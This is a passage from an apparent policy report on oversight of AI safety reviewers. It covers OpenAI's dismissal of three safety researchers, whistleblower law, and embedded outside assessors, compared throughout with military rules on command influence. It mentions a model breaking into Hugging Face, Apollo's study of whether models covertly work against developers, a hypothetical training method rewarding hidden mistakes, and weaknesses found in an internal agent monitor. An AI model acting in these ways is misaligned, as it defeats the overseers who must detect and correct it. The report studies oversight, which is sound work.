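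Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues credit her with the term "pacing", which spread through a petition that 394 OpenAI employees signed. OpenAI also used the word in the title of its August announcement about slowing training.

OpenAI reportedly began to suspect a leak after The Information reported on 1 September that Astra used a technique that improved its performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings that month, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. These details come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI suspected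 the researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

OpenAI had some reason to be nervous when it dismissed the three researchers, because one of its engineers had recently been arrested and accused of bugging a meeting room that executives used.

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, and the three researchers published their letter a week later. The next morning, OpenAI said on X that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

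### What each side says

OpenAI has given few details. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Most of what is known about the individual allegations comes from the dismissed researchers or from newspapers' unnamed sources.

| Issue | OpenAI's position | The researchers' position | What is undisclosed |
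|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with METR | It has not linked the dismissals to METR | Korbak says OpenAI told him that the way he communicated with METR was the reason | Which messages, if any, broke a rule |
| Contact with other outsiders | It reportedly suspected leaks of model designs to Greenblatt | They say they never shared confidential information outside the company | What the Signal chats contained |
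| An executive's email | Wang says OpenAI gave this as its reason | She had access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, and opened a sensitive email by accident | The email and the access records |
| The article about Astra | It reportedly investigated a leak | They deny being the source | Who the source was |
| The rules | They were clear | Rules for the breach investigation were still developing | The text of the rules |

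The dates, the public statements and the broad outline of the three jobs are documented. Korbak says he received the reason for his dismissal orally, so there may be no document to check his account against. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (quoted in Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).

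The accounts conflict less than they seem to. A company can have clear rules about secrets in general and still be improvising its rules for an outside audit. If that happened at OpenAI, both sides could be sincere: the company in believing that Korbak had broken a clear rule, and Korbak in believing that he was doing his job.

It also matters which outsider OpenAI was worried about. OpenAI had invited METR in, so OpenAI's staff had to tell METR things the public didn't know. Neither side has described Greenblatt as having a comparable role in the investigation. Sending him unreleased model designs would be much harder to defend, even if the aim was to make AI safer.

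The letter could be more helpful on this point. The three wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond "the mandates of our jobs". They also wrote that Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them and kept his managers informed. They did not mention Greenblatt or Signal, although by then OpenAI had reportedly asked to see their phones.

The company reportedly found that the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. Many people who worry about security use this setting routinely, although it looks bad. It may also have deleted messages that would have cleared the researchers.

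Wang's case seems different from the other two. OpenAI's first statement accused the three of breaking policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The word "accessing" fits the allegation about the executive's email better than it fits a leak. Wang says she told the executive within minutes that she had opened the message. If that is right, dismissal was a severe response. But there were also rumours about a board-level memo, which the three say OpenAI never raised with them, so the email may not have been its whole case against her.

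### Whether the dismissals were retaliation

The argument that the dismissals were retaliation rests mostly on who the three researchers were and when OpenAI dismissed them. All three worked on finding or limiting dangers in OpenAI's models, and two had just helped to investigate an embarrassing failure. Korbak and Balesni say the company's complaint against them concerned their contact with the kind of outside organisation it had publicly promised to welcome.

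On 12 September Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. At the end of the month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days later. Koch and two co-authors, who support AI whistleblowers, see a contradiction. The timing is awkward, but a promise to admit auditors through an agreed channel does not permit every employee to share whatever they like.

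OpenAI had already dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over alleged leaks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Two similar disputes could mean that OpenAI uses secrecy rules against critics, or equally that safety researchers, who often have friends at other organisations, are more relaxed about secrecy than their employer.

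Some facts count against retaliation. OpenAI itself had commissioned METR's audit, and METR was able to publish a detailed report. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in November it named METR as one of its embedded assessors. The petition also identified hundreds of staff OpenAI could have punished if it had wanted to retaliate against those who asked it to slow down.

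A dismissal can also have two motives. An executive who is tired of a researcher's objections may find a real breach of the rules and punish it more severely than he would if a friend had committed it. To test for that, an investigator would need to know how OpenAI treated other employees who mishandled similar information. OpenAI has not published anything that would allow the comparison.

### Whether an outsider could doubt the remaining reviewers

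As in *Boyce*, the question is what an informed observer would think, regardless of OpenAI's motive. Such an observer would ask whether a safety researcher still employed at OpenAI can now give an outside auditor bad news without worrying about the consequences.

There is good reason to doubt it. Wang wrote that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". She has an obvious interest in saying so, and no current employee has publicly confirmed that colleagues are afraid. But even a reviewer who doesn't believe that OpenAI punished the three for their views has reason to be cautious, because he cannot tell which messages to METR were acceptable and which would get him fired. Vague disciplinary offences left Canada's military judges similarly exposed. The reviewer's safest response is to share less, and an auditor may never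 know what he left out.

The comparison with *Boyce* is limited because the court's observer knows all the facts in the record, while people outside OpenAI know very few. If the company showed that the three had sent model designs to someone with no right to see them, much of the doubt would disappear. OpenAI may have decent reasons for not publishing the evidence, including the privacy of the people involved and the secrecy of the designs. It could still let someone independent read the file and report whether the findings support the dismissals.

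Outsiders already doubted the company's openness. In early September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its models' failures. Casar's office had asked in its August letter whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned of the risk before the breach. Members of Congress later cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned of it months earlier. Executives had replied that testing had to move fast to ship models on time. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's answer to the August letter did not mention those warnings.

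No public information shows that either of those two employees was one of the three researchers. Still, a current reviewer can see that an internal warning about monitoring didn't prevent the breach, and that contact with outsiders is now risky.

### The letter to the oversight bodies

The letter went to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. None of them is known to have replied or opened an inquiry. The committee keeps its proceedings confidential, so an inquiry could be under way in private.

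In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, to avoid changes that make its models harder to monitor, to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, and to circulate the letter among staff. They did not ask for their jobs back or for a formal investigation.

The committee is the best placed of the three recipients to investigate. It is responsible for overseeing OpenAI's "safety and security processes and practices", according to a document quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring. That responsibility seems to include how the company treats the people who carry out those processes. The advisory group is in a weaker position because it would have to question a decision by the leaders who appoint it.

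Even the committee might have a conflict of interest. Balesni says he coordinated his work with board members and senior executives and understood that they supported it. He has not named them. If any of them sit on the committee, they are potential witnesses and should leave the inquiry to others.

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman, asking him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Constantin reports that the lawmakers set a deadline of 13 November. No answer is publicly known, and a letter from individual members of Congress cannot compel one.

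### What California law protects

Employment in California is generally at will, so a company can usually dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid. Since 1 January 2026, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has banned developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report serious dangers.

The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents", which include losing control of a model in a way that causes death or injury. Korbak and Balesni very probably qualified. Wang probably did too, although a company could argue that managing a programme is different from managing the risk. An engineer in an ordinary product team who found the same danger would have to rely on older, more general laws.

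SB 53 also protects disclosures only if the employee makes them to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. METR and Greenblatt do not fall into any of these categories.

A sensible reason to leave outside researchers off the list is that, unlike government officials, they may have no legal duty to keep trade secrets confidential. But the list excludes many of the people best able to judge whether a technical warning is right.

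The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53 itself, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

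The second ground may be more useful to a reviewer. For example, Casar's August letter says that OpenAI rated a model high risk for cybersecurity but released it in February 2026 without certain safeguards that its *Preparedness Framework* prescribed. OpenAI's reason was that the model could not act on its own for long periods. A reviewer who reasonably thought the release broke the framework that SB 53 requires could have told the attorney general without having to show that 50 people might die.

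An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The employee must first show that the protected disclosure more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule suits cases of mixed motives, because the employee doesn't have to show that the disclosure was the only cause. A court can order temporary relief during the case and make the company pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

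SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give anyone who files a report monthly updates. It must also share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. This gives directors a source of information that doesn't depend on the chief executive.

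On the public facts, SB 53 would probably not help the three researchers much, because they describe contact with outside organisations, which the law does not protect. Any of them who had also warned a manager about a qualifying danger would have a stronger claim, but none has publicly given such a warning as the reason for their dismissal. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers all employees who report suspected violations of law to a government agency or a superior, but it does not protect contact with outside researchers either.

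### The federal bills

The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with colleagues from both parties. House members introduced a matching bill. The Act would protect employees and contractors, whether or not they work on safety. It would also protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law.

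Under the bill, an employee would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department took too long. An employee who won could get the job back, with double back pay. Companies could not use employment contracts to remove these rights. Korbak and his colleagues would still have had a problem, because the bill protects reports to regulators, Congress and people inside the company, but not private messages to outside researchers.

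In October 2026 the House Democrats were still asking Altman for a promise, which they would probably not have needed if such a law had been in force. The White House accord is not a substitute for such a law, because President Trump called its commitments "morally binding", and an employee cannot sue over a moral obligation.

### How the military rule differs

SB 53 protects a person who reports a danger to the right authority. Article 37 protects panel members, defence lawyers and others in military courts for doing their ordinary work, without requiring them to make such a report first.

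This difference matters because most safety review is routine. A tester may report that a result is uncertain or that a one-week test was too short, or give an auditor a frank answer. These can be the most useful things a reviewer does, but they may not reveal a "specific and substantial danger", so a manager who gave the tester a poor rating for them might not be violating SB 53.

The side accused of interference also has a heavier burden under the *Biagase* test. A researcher in California has to prove more than a military defendant before the burden of proof shifts to the other side, and the company then has to meet a lower standard than the government does.

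The remedies also serve different purposes. A military court can stop a prosecution affected by command influence, as it did in *Gilmet*. SB 53's whistleblower rules let a court help the employee, but not delay the model that the employee was reviewing. A company that badly wants to launch might accept the cost of a lawsuit.

California's SB 53 is stronger than Article 37's rule on performance reports in one respect. It bans retaliation in general, so it could cover a dismissal, a demotion or a worse assignment, whether or not anyone wrote down the reason.

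Neither law protects someone who actually leaks secrets. A military defence lawyer could not excuse passing classified documents to a friend as zeal for a client, and a safety researcher should not be able to excuse a similar leak as concern for the public. It is hard, though, to punish leaks without also frightening employees who talk to auditors for legitimate reasons. OpenAI could adapt Article 37 by forbidding managers to hold dealings with an approved auditor against an employee who broke no written rule in force at the time.

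## OpenAI's embedded assessors: outside reviewers on the company's terms

About six weeks after dismissing the three researchers, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work inside the company to examine its models. OpenAI does not employ these assessors, so it cannot deny them a promotion or fire them over a finding, but it can still decide who comes in, what they see and how much of their evidence is made public. By early December, one of the four was complaining that OpenAI had reduced its assignment.

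### Six days in the summer

OpenAI had tried something similar after the Hugging Face breach, when it asked METR to investigate. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026). The investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far more material than their small team could read, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis, and the agents were often unreliable.

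Even an honest investigator can give a company an incomplete report if the visit is short and some of the evidence is unavailable. These limits don't mean that anyone pressured METR.

METR published a detailed report on the breach. In an earlier exercise with AI companies, METR wrote the public report and each company approved which of its non-public information could appear, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. If OpenAI had the same right in the summer, METR controlled its conclusions, but OpenAI could keep some of the evidence for them out of the report. That is a sensible way to protect trade secrets, though a sceptical reader may need the withheld evidence to judge the conclusions.

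### The September pledges

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who could check whether developers follow their own safety practices. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its unilateral promise to pause. The promise to admit evaluators is much easier to keep, since it doesn't require the company to stop building while its rivals continue.

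Anthropic had already hosted an embedded evaluator in March 2026, when a single METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents and found several weaknesses it had not known about. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. It took place six months before Anthropic promised an ongoing arrangement, so it is evidence that the company can host an evaluator, but not that it has kept that promise.

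In November METR also published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own model development. The findings raised concern about how close the leading companies were to AI that improves itself, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so METR was evidently able to publish findings at a time when they could embarrass the company. But a single report provides less oversight than a permanent presence inside the company.

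Sam Altman matched the pledge on 12 September, promising independent evaluators "employee-like access". The phrase is vague because an intern and a chief scientist have different levels of access. Charnock and colleagues usefully define it as the access a company gives its own staff who do similar risk assessments, or its senior alignment researchers.

Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders needed this kind of access because the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach arose long before a model was ready for release. Outside groups had often tested only finished models. The next day, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the new programmes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on companies' decisions.

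OpenAI had published its own principles on 22 September. They centred on safety claims, which are specific assertions about a model that can be tested against evidence, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Developers would get time to fix problems before assessors published them, and could request redactions.

Apollo also favours testing claims, with good reason, since a precise claim is harder to evade than a general assurance. But the company writes the claims, so an assessor who checks each one carefully might miss a danger that nobody at the company thought to make a claim about. OpenAI did write that assessors' access should help them find risks the company had missed.

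### What OpenAI agreed to

The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November has separate protocols for scope, on-site work, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The details vary between the four organisations.

Each assessor has a different subject. Apollo is examining whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and also has a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitoring. METR can set its own priorities within that run, though OpenAI selected it.

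Goodfire, an interpretability company, studies what happens inside the models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work could make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to outside review.

**On-site access.** Assessors work at OpenAI's offices, where the company can show them material it would not send elsewhere. OpenAI says they get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and discussions with staff. Transluce's staff will use devices that OpenAI provides. This arrangement protects secrets, but it could also let the company see which leads an assessor is following.

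Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually clear about the limits on the assessors' access. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can review selected tests, a large number of transcripts and safety case documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

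OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These grounds give it less discretion than an American commander, who chooses the panel members he thinks "best qualified", but OpenAI still applies them itself to the people who will judge its work.

Transluce first takes a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI, and can then go to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also raise concerns directly with the committee, which will receive the unredacted report.

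This term may be the most valuable in the programme, because it lets Transluce report to the directors without any executive editing what it says. The public may still never learn what the directors do in response.

**Conflicts of interest.** OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which temporarily restrict where people may work after an assignment. Charnock and colleagues treat these periods as a way to protect a developer's secrets, since a competitor would like to hire someone who has just seen them.

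An assessor's move to OpenAI itself is a bigger worry for independence than a move to a competitor. Like the judge in Bergdahl's case, an assessor who hopes for a job with one side has a reason to be agreeable, and a rule against joining competitors would not remove that reason. A whole organisation can have the same conflict of interest. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money suggests some independence, but readers of Goodfire's findings should still know about OpenAI's interest in buying it.

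**Publication.** Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

The ban on internal models is a serious restriction, because one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. If Transluce found the same danger in another such model, it could tell the committee but not the public. OpenAI understandably wants to keep competitors from learning what its next product can do, but redactions and a delay could protect that information without a complete ban.

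### Apollo's team of six

Apollo's assignment is the largest of those whose staffing is public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working within OpenAI for four months, during training, testing and internal use. They plan two public reports, one on what training rewards and the other on testing, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect a model working against the company. Each will list the questions Apollo could not answer.

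Suppose Apollo concludes that a training method rewarded models for hiding mistakes, but the proof is in confidential records. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove the proof, but it may not object simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects its conclusion and readers' ability to judge it. Readers would see a serious allegation with some of the evidence missing, and would know that OpenAI had requested the redaction.

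Employees' statements are harder to use. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team ignored a warning, Apollo cannot publish this unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusion. The rule makes some sense, since an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of what happened. But it lets OpenAI influence which evidence from its own staff is published, and readers learn much less from a refusal to confirm a warning than they would from the warning itself.

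OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reported. OpenAI says the assessors can ask to speak to people it has not already approved.

Employees on the list benefit from having clear permission to talk. Such permission might have prevented part of the dispute over the three dismissed researchers. An employee who is not on the list cannot approach Apollo without the company finding out. Someone with bad news about a manager may well stay quiet, and Apollo could not report a refused attestation for a conversation that never took place.

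Apollo calls its freedom to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot. If OpenAI restricts an assessment and then presents the result as thorough, Apollo is free to contradict it, although this freedom doesn't give Apollo any more evidence.

### The dispute over access

Several critics thought the programme fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot because nobody was forcing OpenAI to run it, but noted that the company presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. He took that as a sign that OpenAI was retreating from the stronger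 commitment.

OpenAI gave several reasons for starting this way. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to the sensitive tools and models that mattered most for testing safety claims. A spokesperson said that no standards for embedded assessments existed yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. The company also has secrets to protect, and Charnock and colleagues accept that on-site evaluators may come across sensitive information by accident and that hosting them takes time from other work.

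These are good reasons to begin cautiously. Full access to Slack, for example, would presumably expose private complaints and business plans that have nothing to do with safety. Transluce also intends to return in early 2027 for a broader assessment, although the two sides have not settled the details. But Altman's pledge did not mention a cautious first phase, and on the evidence so far, OpenAI has not kept it. Transluce has written that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and it has little reason to understate what it received if it wants to be invited back.

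In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training", as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He added that OpenAI was disappointed at "this attempt to influence decision making" while discussions continued.

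Chen's reply leaves room for OpenAI to give Apollo more access later. It also means the two sides were still negotiating that access more than two weeks after announcing the programme. In November, OpenAI had promised access to selected "models and training checkpoints" for the first stage alone. If Meinke described the offer correctly, OpenAI then offered Apollo one part of one model's training, which is hard to reconcile with the plural "models", although the word "selected" had left the choice to OpenAI.

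Nightingale thought the access was too limited for Apollo to assess the claims it had agreed to assess. Apollo had said earlier that the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo accepted the terms anyway, perhaps because some access was better than none and a pilot might lead to more.

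Apollo's right to speak about its conditions clearly had some force, since using it embarrassed OpenAI within three weeks. But Chen also publicly reprimanded Apollo in responding. Assessors have no protection like Article 37 against such reprimands, and METR, Transluce and Goodfire could all see how OpenAI responded to the first complaint.

### Which pressures remain

The table sets the pilot terms beside the ones that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

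| Question | OpenAI's pilots | Charnock and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the assessor? | OpenAI chooses the organisations and approves Transluce's staff | Terms on independence, agreed in advance |
| Who can remove or pay the assessor? | OpenAI can decline to renew; Transluce takes no payment | A continuous arrangement |
| Who decides what the assessor examines? | OpenAI sets the scope and rules on Transluce's requests | Assessors get what they request unless the company gives a specific reason |
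| Does the finding bind? | No | No, but the company publishes a plan for responding |
| Who can correct interference? | The Safety and Security Committee, for Transluce | The board or a similar body, and later a government agency |

The pilots remove most of the pressure a manager can put on an individual. OpenAI executives do not write the assessors' performance reports or control their careers at Apollo or METR. The company also has a harder time hiding an unwelcome conclusion, because Apollo and Transluce write their own reports and can describe what OpenAI withheld.

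Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace, so money is less of a problem there than it might have been. The financial terms for Apollo, METR and Goodfire are less clear. Even an unpaid assessor can depend on the company, because access gives it research material, publicity and influence that it could not get elsewhere.

OpenAI keeps control over scope and time, similar to the control India's defence ministry has over the Armed Forces Tribunal. Charnock and colleagues propose requiring the company to justify refusing access to a document, so that assessors would not have to argue for each new one. This would probably help more than adding assessors, because six would not do much better than two without access to the relevant records.

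Transluce's published terms also do not require OpenAI to delay a model's release until the report is ready, or to respond to the report's recommendations. A correct finding could therefore be published too late to affect the release.

It is also unclear who can end the arrangement. Transluce's published terms don't cover early termination or what would happen to an unfinished report. In practice, OpenAI controls the building, the computers and the invitation for 2027. Throwing out an assessor in the middle of a dispute would hurt the company's reputation, but letting the pilot expire would attract much less attention.

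US federal rules give inspectors in nuclear power and banking access without an invitation from the company. AI law has started to move in that direction. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with its safety requirements. Developers covered by the law cannot skip the audit, but after a bad one they can hire a different auditor the next year.

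## What the cases share, and where the military comparison fails

Every reform described so far took some power away from the people who wanted a particular result but left them with others. American commanders still choose the members of a panel, although they may not threaten them. India's defence ministry administers the tribunal whose rulings it cannot dictate. OpenAI's executives decide what the embedded assessors see, even though they do not write the assessors' performance reports.

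The table compares the main bodies using the five questions from the first section.

| Body | Who appoints it? | Who can remove, pay or promote its members? | Who decides what it examines, and for how long? | Does its finding bind? | Who outside can correct interference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US court-martial panel | Convening authority | Military superiors, who may not consider panel work in reports | Whoever sends the charges to trial | Yes, subject to appeal | Civilian appeals court |
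| US lead special trial counsel | The armed service | Civilian secretary, for cause | Statute, with some discretion | Yes, on sending charges to trial | Civilian appeals court, in cases that reach trial |
| Canadian military judges | Federal cabinet | Cabinet, if a committee of judges recommends removal | Chief Military Judge assigns cases | Yes, subject to appeal | Civilian appeal courts |
| India's Armed Forces Tribunal | Government, on a selection committee's recommendation | Government, usually after an inquiry | Statute, within the resources the government provides | Yes, but enforcement is weak | High Courts and Supreme Court |
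| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Company leadership | Written policy, within leadership's timetable | No | Nobody with a formal role |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI Foundation's board | OpenAI Foundation's board | The committee | Yes, on releases | Two attorneys general |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI chooses the organisations | Their own employers, though OpenAI can decline to renew | OpenAI | No | Nobody with a formal role |
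| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Existing trustees | The trust, mostly from company briefings | Only on its choice of directors | Unclear |
| Outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | Anthropic, by not hiring them again | Written policy, with reviews at the trust's request | No | Nobody with a formal role |

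The military bodies all make binding decisions, and outside courts can correct at least some interference with each. Among the company bodies, only OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has comparable power over a release. But Anthropic's trustees are more independent than American panel members in one respect, because they depend on one another for renewal, while panel members still depend on military superiors for promotion.

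### Four protections and the ways round them

A ban on interference works best against threats made in front of witnesses. Colonel Shaw warned Gilmet's lawyer in front of others, but a private hint might have stayed secret. The U.S. Code also lets a superior take a case from a junior commander, and an executive under a similar ban could still give a model's review to a more agreeable team.

In *Unraveling Unlawful Command Influence*, the American law professor Monu Bedi (2016) asked why military courts were stricter with commanders than civilian courts were with prosecutors who abused their position. Military courts ignored commanders' intentions and put the burden of proof on the government. Before the 2019 amendment, they also did not let the accused give up a claim of unlawful command influence in a plea deal. This may be partly because commanders, unlike prosecutors, have great power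 over their subordinates and lack legal training and a lawyer's ethical duties.

Most executives fit that description too, so the military rules suit a company better than the civilian ones. The rule on plea deals would be especially useful, because a company should not be able to make a reviewer drop a complaint of interference in return for severance pay or another year of access. However, Bedi concedes there are no data on whether the stricter rules deter more misconduct.

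Giving the decision to a separate office protects it from the local boss, but whoever can dismiss the head of that office can still unsettle everyone in it, as the Army did when it removed Brigadier General Wells. The local boss can also work around that office with any powers he has kept. In *Kruse*, a general brought different charges over the same conduct after the prosecutor had declined the case. Similarly, if a company's safety policy covered only full releases, a product manager could avoid review by calling a launch a research preview.

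Secure tenure stops a superior from using a reviewer's job or pay as leverage, but it did not prevent the disciplinary system from keeping Canada's chief military judge off the bench for about two years. Companies can also get around tenure by changing the safety policy that a protected reviewer has to apply.

An outside appeal can reverse a bad result, but India's tribunal shows how empty seats and ignored orders can weaken that safeguard. Outsiders who examine AI models are more vulnerable than that tribunal because they need the company's cooperation before they can start. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who can examine their models and in what form. Researchers who probe models without an agreement risk losing access or facing legal threats.

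### A verdict and a forecast

A court-martial panel considers a fixed charge about an event that has already happened, though the evidence may be poor. A safety reviewer has to estimate what a model might do for millions of users, some of whom will try things that no tester thought of. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains that this is hard because many of the risks have no precedent, so developers have to rely on forecasts, and because nobody can test for every ability a model might have.

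Interference with a tester's risk estimate is harder to detect than interference with the selection of a court-martial panel. Judges in *Riesbeck* could compare the panel with the pool of eligible members, but nobody has a correct figure to compare with the tester's. Suppose a tester privately puts the chance of serious misuse at 5 percent but writes 3 percent after talking to an executive. Both figures may be defensible, and the tester may sincerely believe the second one.

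Time also matters more in a safety review than in a trial, because a shorter test of a model produces less evidence. Hurrying a trial may lead to a worse verdict, but it doesn't change what the accused did or how much evidence of it exists.

A company should not copy the criminal burden of proof either. Criminal courts make the prosecution prove its case because they treat convicting an innocent person as worse than freeing a guilty one. If safety reviewers had to prove a model dangerous before anyone could hold it back, the company would resolve most doubts in favour of release. The *Biagase* test is safer to copy because it makes the side accused of interference disprove the accusation. The test does not settle who should have to prove that a model is safe.

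### Who complains, and to whom

An accused soldier has a strong reason to look for interference, but the people a dangerous model might hurt don't know they are at risk, and may never learn that an executive cut a test short. The reviewer knows about the shortened test, but has a career to protect and colleagues who have spent months preparing the launch.

A company therefore needs records that someone checks even if nobody objects. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording each important decision before anyone acts on it. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, and whether anyone could still reverse it. It would also cover early choices, such as which tests to run, because a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions.

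An independent supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. Only the supervisor would see the names of people who had objected, so a junior employee could object more safely. This would help a great deal with formal decisions, but less with informal conversations, which people can leave out of the record.

An accused soldier can also take a complaint to a court. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) states, "No forum exists before which labs must justify safety decisions." This slightly overstates the gap, since OpenAI has made formal safety commitments to two attorneys general and Illinois law requires large developers to commission an annual audit. But if the chief executive overrules a reviewer, the reviewer still has no outside body to appeal to.

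An exact copy of the military appeal system would be much too slow for AI. Riesbeck's appeals took years, and an AI company would have replaced the model several times by then. *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a Just Security article by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, similarly calls oversight that only responds to individual cases after harm "structurally too slow for AI". An appeal over a safety review would have to take place before the launch, within days or weeks.

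### What executives know and reviewers may not

The military comparison is unfair to executives in one respect, because a chief executive is supposed to want the company's products to succeed, while a commander is not supposed to want a particular person convicted. The chief executive also answers for the company's legal obligations and may know things the testers don't, such as that a competitor has already released a model with the same abilities or that customers urgently need a security improvement in the new one.

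A commander's opinion about the right punishment can itself be unlawful influence, according to a precedent the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces cited in *United States v. Chikaka* (2017). A company couldn't apply that rule to its executives without stopping them from discussing their own product. A more workable rule would let executives argue openly with a reviewer's finding but forbid them to reward or punish the reviewer for it.

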